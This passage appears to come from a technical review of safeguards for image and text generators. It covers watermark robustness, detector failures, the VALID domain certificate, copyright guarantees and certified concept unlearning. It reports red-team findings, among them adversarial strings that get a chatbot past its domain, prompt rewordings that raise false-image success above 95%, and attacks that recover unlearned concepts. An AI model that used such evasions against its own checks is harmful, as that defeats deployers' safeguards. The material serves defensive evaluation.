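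### Correct figures on the wrong bars

A transcript also leaves out whatever a picture conveys by length, angle or position. For example, a bar chart might show the share of households with fast broadband in three regions. If the vertical axis runs from 0% to 50% and is 500 pixels high, each percentage point should take up 10 pixels.

| Region | Official figure | Printed figure | Height of bar | Value the bar shows |
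|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 40% | 200 pixels | 20% |
| Centre | 44% | 44% | 300 pixels | 30% |
| South | 48% | 48% | 480 pixels | 48% |

The text check finds three supported claims and passes the chart. A reader who only glances at the chart will think South has more than twice North's coverage, when the real ratio is 1.2.

To catch the error, a checker has to measure the bars and convert their heights into values:

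value = lowest value on the axis + (height of bar / height of axis) × range of the axis

It can then compare each result with the printed figure. *Bar-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that extracts values from bar charts. *ChartRevive* (2026), which rebuilds charts from images, measures text errors and value errors separately. In the broadband chart, the text has no errors, but the bars are off by 50%, 32% and 0%.

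Even this check would pass some misleading charts. If the axis started at 35%, South's bar would be 2.6 times as tall as North's, although every bar matched its figure. The deployer would need another rule, such as requiring bars to start at zero.

Generators make both kinds of error, and a model that is good at one part of a chart may be bad at the other. *ArtChart* (2026) scores data geometry and text separately, apparently out of 10. On bar charts made from a text prompt, GPT-Image-2 scored 8.79 for geometry and 5.68 for text, while Qwen-Image-2 scored 5.18 and 8.19. A text check would therefore help a deployer of Qwen-Image-2 much less than a deployer of GPT-Image-2. *IGenBench* (2026), a test of generated infographics, also has separate questions about printed labels, the marks that represent data, and how values map to size or position. On average across the models tested, pie charts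 satisfied 53% of the questions, and bump charts, which show how rankings change over time, satisfied 25%.

### One thousand false claims

A generator may also draw a false document because the user asked for one. *False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often commercial generators do this. The researchers counted a claim as false if it was a specific statement about one real entity and reliable evidence showed the statement to be untrue. They excluded fiction, open controversies and ambiguous statements. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote most of the candidate claims, and the researchers collected or constructed another 239 by hand. Five people checked whether each of the 1,586 candidates was false, specific and plausible. After removing near-duplicates, the team kept 100 claims in each of ten subjects, including elections, health and the economy.

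Fixed templates turned each claim into ten prompts, one for each format, such as a newspaper page, a television news screen, a chat or a documentary photograph. The 10,000 prompts went to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2, xAI's Grok Imagen 2.0 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash. GPT-5.4 then graded each picture from 1 to 5 on how convincingly it presented the claim as true, and only a 5 counted as a success.

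The researchers also asked each generator whether the claims were true. Nano Banana 2 answered in text, while the other three had to answer with a picture. An OCR program, EasyOCR, extracted the words from each picture, and GPT-5.4 used the picture and the transcript to classify the verdict as "misinformation", "not misinformation" or "uncertain". The researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to report the picture's stance without using prior knowledge of the claim.

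| Generator | Claims recognised as false | Successes, all formats | Successes, newspaper page | Successes, documentary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% | 92.3% | 23.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% | 94.0% | 74.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 23.0% |

The average success rate was 74%. GPT-Image-2 identified every claim as false but still produced a fully convincing picture for about three quarters of the prompts, so an inability to identify false claims doesn't explain its failure. The subject mattered less than the format, with GPT-Image-2's success rate ranging from 69% on education to 84% on health. When a program rewrote the prompts, every generator's success rate rose above 95%.

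The recognition rates for Grok Imagen and Seedream may be too low, because a generator that ignores the question and illustrates a false claim appears to endorse it. Ye and colleagues' control with true claims doesn't rule this out. All four generators identified more than 90% of those claims correctly, but a generator that illustrates every claim would also pass. Nano Banana 2's perfect score isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model never had to draw its answer.

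The success rates depend on a single grader, GPT-5.4, which is made by the same company as one of the generators. Its instructions combine two questions, whether the picture contains the whole claim and whether it looks believable. Twenty people also rated 1,000 of the pictures, but only for visual credibility. Their ratings followed the same pattern across formats as the VLMs' ratings.

A score of 4 still means that the picture clearly and credibly supports the claim, with minor weaknesses, so a score below 5 doesn't mean that the generator refused. GPT-Image-2's documentary photographs averaged 3.99, although fewer than a quarter scored 5. The published rates therefore probably understate how many pictures could deceive someone.

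Nano Banana 2's results also seem to come from a much smaller sample. Its percentages for every format and subject fit a total of 446 successes in 799 pictures, which is about 80 pictures per format instead of 1,000. With so few, its rate for a single format could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### Whether existing filters help

Ye and colleagues tested three older output filters. The Stable Diffusion safety checker intercepted 8% to 31% of attempts, depending on the generator. GPT-4o, prompted to check images, intercepted 9% to 32%, and Q16 31% to 57%. It makes sense that filters for nudity and violence do badly here, but the figures are hard to interpret. They count an attempt as intercepted if it doesn't lead to a picture with full marks. By that definition, 23% of direct prompts to GPT-Image-2 would count as intercepted without any filter, yet the figure with the safety checker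 is 8%, so the filter results may come from a different set of prompts. They also give no results for true claims, so Q16's higher rate could just mean that it flags many news pages.

The researchers' remedy is to place an instruction before the prompt, telling the generator to check the central claim against its own knowledge and to refuse if the claim is false, misleading or impossible to verify. Explicit fiction and satire are exempt. The instruction blocked 93% of attempts with Nano Banana 2 and 76% with GPT-Image-2, but only 36% with Grok Imagen. It costs almost nothing, but it would probably also block true news more recent than the generator's training data. Because it acts before generation, a deployer would still need to check the finished picture for claims that the generator added.

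*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims that had recently spread, five in each of six areas, such as health, US politics and Russian influence operations. The generator produced a convincing picture for every claim at the first attempt. For three claims, it added persuasive details that the prompt hadn't mentioned, including a real news presenter and a chief executive's name on an invented post. Thirty claims are a small sample, and a generator that complied 95% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of producing pictures for all 30.

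A test of video generation gave similar results. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested the video generator Sora 2 on 20 recent false claims. They left out claims centred on named officials, because Sora already had a rule against depicting public figures. Sora made videos for 11 claims at the first attempt and for 16 in total after up to two rewordings. Most of the videos were imitation news broadcasts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Sora refused the other four claims.

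Health researchers found much larger differences between products. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* (2026) covers ten image generators and five themes, such as vaping as healthy or alcohol as safe in pregnancy. The team wrote ten prompts per theme and sent each one to every generator twice. Two reviewers judged the output, and a third settled disagreements. They rated 521 of the 1,000 attempts as potentially harmful, with rates from 0% for ChatGPT to 98% for Reve. Among video generators, the rate was 52% for Sora and 30% for Google's Flow.

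ChatGPT's zero contrasts with GPT-Image-2's 84% on the health claims of Ye and colleagues. The versions and prompts differed, but the kind of request may matter more. A content policy can forbid pictures that glamorise smoking by naming the subject, but a newspaper page with a false health story looks like any other, so identifying it requires a fact check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports results for political content and eight other categories, but none specifically for false factual claims.

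A little evidence suggests that access to good references helps. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a similar NewsGuard test of voice assistants, in which ChatGPT repeated false claims 45% of the time and Gemini 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none. The paper attributes Alexa+'s result to its access to accurate news sources, but other differences between the products may also contribute to the gap.

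### Scenes without words

Documentary photographs had the lowest success rate for every generator that Ye and colleagues tested. The researchers suggest that the generators have stronger safeguards for this format. A simpler explanation is that many claims are hard to express without words. For example, a photograph of people loading boxes into a lorry doesn't show that a ministry has withdrawn a vaccine. These pictures' high average scores fit this explanation better than they fit widespread refusals.

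The claim can come from outside the picture. One of NewsGuard's pictures shows people rummaging in a ballot drop box. It supports a false claim only because the viewer believes it shows Pima County, Arizona, in November 2025. The same picture could be a still from a television drama, realistic satire, or training material for election staff. A real photograph posted with the wrong date has the same problem.

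A fact-checker therefore has to judge the picture together with its caption, place and date. An output guardrail has only the picture and the prompt. If the prompt names the county and the election, the guardrail can check that claim. But a user can ask for "people opening a ballot box at night" and write the caption after downloading the picture, when the guardrail can no longer check it. Blocking every realistic picture of a ballot box would prevent this, but it would also stop the television producer and the trainer.

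What is published about a picture after it appears is often better evidence than the picture itself. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on misleading images, Grok and one Gemini model correctly debunked some of the claims by citing Full Fact's own articles, once these were online. Without such evidence, a chatbot may not recognise even an image it generated. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) reports that when users in the Philippines asked a chatbot about a viral photograph of a lawmaker, it failed to identify the photograph as fabricated, although the same chatbot had generated it.

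### Marks that record a picture's origin

Since a guardrail can't check a caption that someone adds later, developers also mark pictures so that people can find out where they came from. These marks record a picture's origin (its provenance) but don't show whether its content is true.

C2PA, an industry standard, records a picture's history in metadata. The software that makes or edits the picture writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about the picture's origin and changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed the manifest and whether it has changed since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't certify that the statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) also distinguishes the history of a file from whether its content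 truthfully represents an event. For example, a staged photograph from a real camera can have an accurate manifest.

Google's SynthID puts the mark in the picture instead. A neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. This invisible watermark holds less information than a manifest but can survive a screenshot, which discards the metadata. OpenAI now uses both manifests and watermarks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's public checking tool draws no firm conclusion if it finds no mark, because someone may have removed it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing mark would be suspicious only if nearly all pictures, including ordinary photographs, had one.

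Watermarks do well in laboratory tests of mild changes. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested openly licensed watermarks on 85 images. One watermark, PixelSeal, kept 99.8% of its hidden bits after ordinary JPEG compression. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, gives a second-hand figure of over 99% for SynthID's image watermark after common edits.

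Cropping can be much more damaging. In July 2026 Reuters made 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image and ran them through Meta's own detector, which looks for a different watermark. According to the report that GDN Online republished, the detector verified all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. EBU Spotlight (2026) describes a case in which SynthID's detector also missed the watermark, in a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture.

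Metadata often disappears when somebody uploads a file. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted an AI video with a metadata marker on eight social platforms. According to the copy in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the marker, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

In March 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested whether platforms that had promised to label AI-generated content did so. It posted more than 200 pictures and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to these platforms.

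| Platform | Share labelled as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts, so most platforms have improved. Whether a platform labels a post also depends on the generator. The press standards body IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in the March audit, while some pictures from Meta AI got a label on Instagram but none on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube.

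New laws in California and the EU require many AI companies to offer public detectors. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS found no dedicated public detector at seven of the 13 providers they examined. Only one of the available detectors identified every test image from its own company's generator.

Detectors can also flag real pictures. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Even a correct label does not show how much of a picture is real, because "made or edited" covers both an invented riot and a real photograph with a brightened sky.

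A mark that survives may not change what viewers believe. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that people had shared as proof that police had pepper-sprayed protesters. All three still had the visible "Sora" watermark, and they got millions of views.

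## Keeping a generator within a permitted domain

A picture can pass every check described so far and still be wrong for the product that made it. If a furniture shop offers an image generator for planning living rooms, a harmless and accurate drawing of a steam engine is outside its target domain. A classifier can block most such pictures, but its measured error rate applies only to prompts like those in the test, and a user who keeps rewording a request may find one that gets through. For language models, there is a method with a proven limit that holds for every prompt, including prompts written to break the system. (A conformal guarantee is weaker in this respect, because it covers only new cases similar to the labelled examples.)

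### How VALID limits a language model

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) call such a limit a domain certificate in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. In their example, a health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters to the request.

An atomic certificate is an upper bound on the probability that the model produces a particular response y, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate is the largest atomic bound across a set of forbidden responses. Nobody can list every response outside the domain, so Emde and colleagues calculate the domain certificate on a finite sample of them.

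Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model L is a capable general model that writes the response. The guide model G is small and has learned only from text in the target domain. G calculates the probability of the response without seeing the prompt, so an attacker can't change that probability by rewording the request. The system works as follows:

1. L writes a response y, with a length of N tokens, to the prompt x.
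2. The system accepts y if log₂[L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN.
3. Otherwise L tries again, and after T failures the system abstains.

The threshold k is the number of bits per token by which L's probability may exceed G's. The system multiplies k by N because the gap between the two probabilities grows with every token.

The bound for the whole system, M, takes three lines to derive:

- The test accepts y only if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).
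- In any one attempt, the probability that L writes y and the test accepts it is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y).
- There are at most T attempts, so M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, which is why the bound holds for every prompt.

Suppose T = 1, k = 2 and N = 10, so 2^(kN) is about one million. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Response in the domain | Response outside it |
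|---|---|---|
| L's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| G's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gap per token | 1.0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Decision | accept | reject |
| G(y) | about 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Bound on M(y given x) | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

An attacker might find another prompt for which L's probability of the second response is only 0.04 per token. The gap would then be exactly 2 bits, so the test would accept the response, but L would generate it only about once in 10¹⁴ attempts, the highest rate the bound allows. The attacker can get the response past the test only with a prompt that makes L very unlikely to generate it.

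The bound of 10⁻⁷ on the first response does no harm, because L's own probability of writing those exact ten tokens is only 10⁻¹⁰.

### What the certificate costs

In their medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, as the main model. They trained a guide model with 184 million parameters, first on about 200,000 biomedical research questions and answers from PubMedQA and then on Llama's own answers. Questions about other subjects, such as geography, represented the forbidden responses. With one attempt per question and the probability of each forbidden response in the test set bounded at 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly blocked 15% of permitted responses.

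They also measured how many PubMedQA questions the system could still answer correctly. A question counted only if Llama chose the right answer and VALID accepted the correct long answer.

| Bound on each forbidden response | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| none | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

VALID does much better as an ordinary detector. With k at 5.35, it rejected 99% of the forbidden responses and only 1% of the medical ones. A lower k gives a tighter bound but makes the test harder for medical answers to pass, so most of the false blocks come from setting k low enough to prove a tight bound.

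The certificate also bounds the probability of each forbidden response separately. Emde and colleagues estimate that a deployer who handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests per second make about 315 million a year, so this estimate is right if only one particular response is forbidden. If many are forbidden, the deployer would have to add up their bounds, and the total could be far higher.

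Emde and colleagues acknowledge other limits. G doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't check whether a response fits the question. For example, a tax chatbot's guide model would accept "Once a year" as an answer to a question about showers as well as one about tax returns. G is also too small to distinguish a correct statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot on the subject of medicine but can't ensure that its advice is correct. An attacker could prompt L to begin its response with a string that raises G's probability. Each response also requires a run of G and possibly several runs of L.

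Emde and colleagues tested VALID only on text. To make it work for pictures, a developer would need exact probabilities, a way to cover near-copies, and a guide model that gives low likelihoods to pictures outside the domain.

### Densities instead of probabilities

A text response has a probability between 0 and 1. A diffusion model works with continuous numbers, so any exact picture has probability zero. The model instead assigns it a probability density, which can be greater than 1 and depends on the units.

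In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by converting 20 small photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness values. The photographs looked the same, but each photograph's log density shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per value.

VALID's acceptance test avoids this problem in theory, because the conversion changes L and G by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, but the factor remains in the bound, where G(y) appears without L.

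Even the density a model assigns to an image is hard to calculate. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) explains that standard diffusion models provide only a lower bound on the likelihood. For a closely related kind of model, software can trace an image back to noise and add up the changes in density along the way. The formula for this is exact, but the result is approximate because the software solves it in small numerical steps and uses a random estimate of the change at each one.

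For a proof, the value for L must never be too low and the value for G must never be too high, or the test could accept a picture that it should reject. A lower bound is therefore safe for G but unsafe for L. Small errors also add up over a whole picture, because a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. An error of 0.01 bits in each would make the bound wrong by a factor of about 1.8 billion.

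### One exact picture and its near-copies

Even if a developer solved this problem and proved that a generator produces one particular forbidden picture with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴, the proof would protect nobody, because it would not cover near-copies that look the same. A colour picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, and raising any combination of them by one step out of 256 makes no visible difference. The number of such near-copies has almost 947,000 digits. Text has a milder form of this problem, since a writer can reword any sentence.

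A useful bound has to cover a whole set of pictures E, such as every picture of a steam engine. Pictures from one generator usually all have the same size, so N is constant and the bounds on single pictures add up neatly:

M(E | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(E)

G(E) is the probability that the guide model produces a picture in the set. Because this is an ordinary probability, it also avoids the problem with units.

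A developer could estimate G(E) by generating pictures with the guide model and using a classifier to detect forbidden ones. If a million pictures contained none, and the classifier missed none, G(E) would be below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. But the factor 2^(kN) is far too large for this estimate to be useful. Even with k at only 0.1 bits per number, it is about 10⁹² for a 32 × 32 pixel picture.

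The developer could instead allow a gap of only 10 bits for the whole picture. The factor would then be 1,024, and the bound would be a useful 0.3%. But a large general generator and a small guide model would hardly ever assign such similar probabilities to a whole picture, so the system would reject almost everything.

### Foreign pictures with higher likelihoods

VALID also assumes that the guide model gives low likelihoods to outputs outside its domain, which is often false for pictures. The standard example compares CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with SVHN, a set of small pictures of house numbers taken from street photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues, cited by Dauncey and colleagues, found that a single model needed 3.46 bits per number to encode CIFAR-10 pictures but only 2.39 for SVHN. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and the average gap over the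 3,072 numbers in each picture is almost 3,300 bits.

Dauncey and colleagues found the same pattern in a diffusion model. The datasets ranked in nearly the same order by likelihood whichever one the model was trained on.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested how well various scores separate pictures in a model's own domain from pictures outside it. The table gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random picture from the domain scores higher than a random one from outside it. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A flow is a model that turns noise into pictures through reversible steps, which makes its density easier to calculate.

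| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against faces | Trained on SVHN, tested against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion likelihood ratio | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.326 |
| Flow likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow likelihood, corrected for complexity | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Diffusion likelihood with intrinsic dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

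Likelihood distinguishes images inside the permitted domain from those outside it almost perfectly when the permitted images are simpler, but it fails badly when they are more complex. For example, a furniture shop's guide model, trained on detailed photographs of rooms, might give a plain cartoon a higher likelihood than a photograph of a sofa.

Using a ratio of two likelihoods, as VALID does, may not solve the problem for images. The ratios in the table did poorly on most of these tests, but they are only indirect evidence about an image version of VALID because they compare different quantities. The flow ratio, for instance, uses a second model trained on distorted pictures instead of a general generator.

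Researchers disagree about why likelihood fails. One explanation is that the single most likely picture is atypical. If a model draws 3,072 numbers from a standard bell curve, the density is highest where every number is zero, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units from that point. Supporters of this explanation, including Nalisnick and colleagues, reject a picture if its likelihood is too low or too high. Le Lan and Dinh instead blame the choice of units, because converting the colours can change which of two pictures has the higher density.

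Other explanations concern the pictures themselves. Likelihood rises as pictures become easier to compress and is highest for completely uniform ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute this to the lower entropy, or variety, of simple datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows respond mainly to local patterns, such as how closely neighbouring pixels match, and smooth pictures of house numbers share these patterns with many photographs.

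Kamkari and colleagues add a geometric explanation, which also explains why these models never generate the foreign pictures. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume. A density spike 1,000 units high and a millionth of a unit wide contains only a thousandth of the total probability. To find such spikes, they estimate a picture's local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the model allows it to vary. They accept a picture only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high enough.

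Adding the dimension raised the diffusion model's score against SVHN from 0.064 to 0.944, which is strong evidence for the geometric explanation. The score of 0.648 against faces suggests that the explanation is incomplete or that the researchers' estimates of dimension are poor. They acknowledge that these estimates differ greatly from those of established methods. They also reject Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the models fit their training data badly, because likelihood fails to separate foreign pictures even from the models' own samples.

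The geometric and local-pattern explanations are compatible. Local patterns can explain why a model assigns high density to the house numbers, and the tiny volume of that high-density region can explain why the model never generates them. If this is right, the paradox makes a bound on single pictures useless, because G(y) is high for the foreign ones. It affects a bound on a whole set less, because G(E) stays low, but G(E) is still multiplied by an enormous factor.

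Some statistics avoid likelihood. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) measures how sharply a picture's path curves as a diffusion model turns it into noise. In the paper's test, this curvature separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with a score of 0.965, compared with 0.091 for likelihood. But curvature isn't a probability, so it can't replace G(y) in the bound.

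### Likelihoods on learned representations

Ding and colleagues made likelihood work by computing it on embeddings, which represent a picture's content more than its individual pixels. They produced the embeddings with an existing image encoder, trained a small diffusion model on them, and used that model's likelihoods to recognise pictures from outside the domain. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

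The best encoder scored an average of 0.952 across four sets of out-of-domain pictures when the domain was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A threshold that passed 95% of the ImageNet pictures also passed about 23% of the out-of-domain ones. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detection method. Among encoders trained without labels, DINOv2 scored 0.932, DINO 0.872 and MAE 0.638.

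The encoder also has to suit the subject. Ding and colleagues tested whether a model trained on tissue without tumours would recognise tumours as foreign. The score was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

These results support the view that low-level pixel patterns cause much of the paradox. An encoder could also reduce the problem of near-copies, because it usually gives similar pictures similar representations. But VALID would still need L's probability for the representation, and an image generator provides at best a density for the picture. A developer could fit another model to the representations of L's outputs, but would have to do this for every possible prompt to keep the guarantee. The method is therefore more useful for detection than for certification.

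### Generators that use image tokens

An autoregressive image generator with a fixed codebook fits VALID much better than a diffusion model, because it provides an exact probability for the whole grid of tokens. A developer could train a small guide model on pictures from the target domain, using the same codebook, and the proof would apply unchanged. L would have to be the distribution the system samples from, including any adjustment that makes likely tokens likelier.

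Near-copies remain a problem. For a grid of 1,024 tokens, with the same values as in the text example (k = 2 and a guide probability of 0.05 per token), the bound on the probability of generating one exact grid is about 10⁻⁷¹⁶. But a codebook of 16,384 entries allows more than 10⁴³⁰⁰ grids, and a great many of them look alike after decoding, so a tiny bound on each grid doesn't rule out near-copies.

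Image tokens may not remove the likelihood paradox. Ding and colleagues note that autoregressive models can also give pictures from outside the permitted domain higher likelihoods than pictures from inside it. The same could happen with tokens, because plain regions are easy to predict whatever the picture shows. A developer would have to measure the effect for each codebook and domain.

### Near access-freeness

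VALID borrows its central idea from a copyright guarantee that does cover near-copies. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a generator p with a "safe" model that has never had access to a protected work C. The generator is near access-free if, for each prompt x and each output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x)

for every protected work and its safe model. Adding this up over the set V of all outputs substantially similar to C gives

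p(V | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(V | x).

A model that never had access to C should be very unlikely to reproduce it. If k is small, the generator can't be much more likely to reproduce C than that model is.

To build such a generator, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two parts so that each protected work is in only one of them. They train a model on each part, q₁ and q₂, and combine them:

p(y | x) = min[q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)] / Z

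Z is the overlap between the two models, a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At least one of the models has never had access to C, and p is at most 1/Z times that model's probability. If Z is 1/2, this factor is 2 and k is 1 bit. If Z is 1/1,000, the factor is 1,000 and k is about 10 bits.

A second version, CP-k, starts with an ordinary generator and rejects any output whose log-probability under that generator is more than k bits higher than under q₁ or q₂. VALID works in much the same way, but uses a guide model in place of q₁ and q₂.

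Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on diffusion models. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10 and treated both as copyrighted. A model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, while q₁ and q₂ each reproduced one. They report that CP-k gave strong protection despite this memorisation. This is encouraging, but the pictures measured only 32 × 32 pixels, and the proof depends on likelihoods that a diffusion model can only estimate.

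The method is harder to use for limiting a domain. For copyright, the safe model lacks only a few works, so it can be almost as capable as the main one, which keeps k small. A furniture shop would need a guide model that is trained only on furniture yet nearly matches the general generator on every picture of a room. If the shop had such a model, it could use that model alone. VALID is attractive for text because its guide model can be much weaker than the main model, but this also makes the gap between them large.

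Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the copyright guarantee, near access-freeness, and still copy training data exactly. With some training methods, a single prompt describing a work's unprotected ideas can be enough to reproduce the work. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so a user could recover a few bits of a work with each of many prompts. VALID's bound likewise applies to one response at a time.

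Cohen also describes an experimental attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that reliably made a model protected by CP-k produce infringing outputs. The attack worked much better with prompts optimised for diffusion models. Some doubt remains because the researchers tested a modified version of CP-k.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also point out that someone who copies a work can't defend themselves by arguing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Removing every duplicate of a protected work from a large generator's training data is also unrealistic, and a missed duplicate may end up in both halves. Cohen still thinks the method may be useful in many ordinary settings. His own proposal protects users whose behaviour would be unlikely to lead to copying if the model had never had access to the work. He proves that differentially private training, which limits the influence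 of each training example, provides this protection, but the proof again requires data without duplicates.

### Certifying that a concept is gone

A deployer can also narrow a generator's domain through concept unlearning, which edits the model's weights so that it stops producing particular concepts, such as violence, an artist's style or a celebrity's face. This changes the model, so it isn't an output guardrail. It also takes the opposite approach to VALID, because the deployer has to name each unwanted concept and everything else stays available.

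Developers usually test unlearning by searching for prompts that bring the removed concept back. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) shows that the result depends on the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, attacks on three models edited to remove sexual content never succeeded. With 10,000 attempts, average success rates reached 8%, 60% and 65%, and were still rising.

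Mansi and colleagues calculate an upper bound, with 99% confidence, on how often the edited model produces the concept near a set of known prompts. They work with the prompt's embedding, which the generator receives in place of the words. For each concept, they train a simple classifier to distinguish prompts with the concept from prompts without it. The classifier gives them one direction along which the embedding becomes more or less associated with the concept.

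They take 600 prompts and move each embedding by many random distances along that direction, near the point where a second classifier stops detecting the concept. If the classifier still detects it, the embedding is a valid test, and the model can generate a picture from it. A third classifier checks the picture. The bound is the sum of five terms:

bound = p₁ + p₂ + e₁ + e₂ + 0.04

p₁ is the share of moved embeddings in which the classifier no longer detects the concept, and p₂ is the share of pictures in which the picture classifier detects it. e₁ and e₂ are the two classifiers' measured error rates, and 0.04 allows for sampling error. To be cautious, Mansi and colleagues count each failed embedding as if it had produced a forbidden picture. Keeping the allowance for sampling error this small requires about 138,000 embeddings and 12,000 pictures per concept.

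For violence in the unedited generator SDXL-Turbo, the sum was

0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.04 = 0.737.

The classifier found violence in only 15.8% of the pictures. A perfectly edited model would still get a bound of about 58% if the other terms stayed the same, so a high bound doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

But a successful attack is direct evidence of failure. The table compares the bound with the strongest of three attacks for each of six unlearning methods on SD-Turbo, a smaller generator. The figures are averages over ten artistic styles, three kinds of unsafe content (hate, sexual content and violence) and ten celebrities.

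| Method | Styles: bound / attack | Unsafe content: bound / attack | Celebrities: bound / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 40% / 38% | 29% / 28% | 11% / 7% |
| ESD | 64% / 60% | 21% / 19% | 55% / 40% |
| MACE | 43% / 50% | 22% / 25% | 54% / 15% |
| SSD | 55% / 38% | 71% / 47% | 65% / 13% |
| UCE | 5% / 3% | 49% / 48% | 5% / 3% |
| CoGFD | 8% / 5% | 20% / 19% | 10% / 9% |

ESD, MACE, SSD and UCE each failed clearly on at least one kind of concept. CoGFD did best overall on SD-Turbo, but on SDXL-Turbo an attack recovered unsafe content 47% of the time. SSD had the highest bounds for unsafe content on both generators. Its bound for celebrities is harder to interpret because the strongest attack succeeded only 13% of the time, which is below the bound. Mansi and colleagues attribute such gaps to risks that the attacks missed, but a loose bound would also produce them.

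Some of the lowest bounds also look lower than the formula allows. On SD-Turbo, the two classifiers' reported accuracies were about 94% and 93%. Their errors and the allowance for sampling would add about 17 percentage points to each bound, yet several published bounds are between 5% and 11%. Unless the classifiers were much more accurate for those concepts, the published figures must omit some of the formula's terms. A deployer should recalculate the bounds before treating them as guarantees.

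The certified neighbourhood is also narrow. It covers movement in one direction around 600 prompts, and the bound limits the average over random distances, not the worst case an attacker would look for. In 4 of the 36 combinations of generator, method and kind of concept, an attack succeeded more often than the upper bound allowed, and three of these involved MACE. Mansi and colleagues attribute these failures to prompts that were meaningless strings of words, which they consider unrealistic, but an attacker has no reason to write readable prompts.

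## Checking and steering an image while it is being generated

An operator can step in while the generator is still removing noise from an image. This comes after concept unlearning, which changes the generator before anyone uses it, and before a policy classifier judges the finished picture. Stopping a forbidden picture partway saves computation, and redirecting it may give the user an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. How well either works depends on how much of the picture is recognisable by then.

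### When a checker can stop

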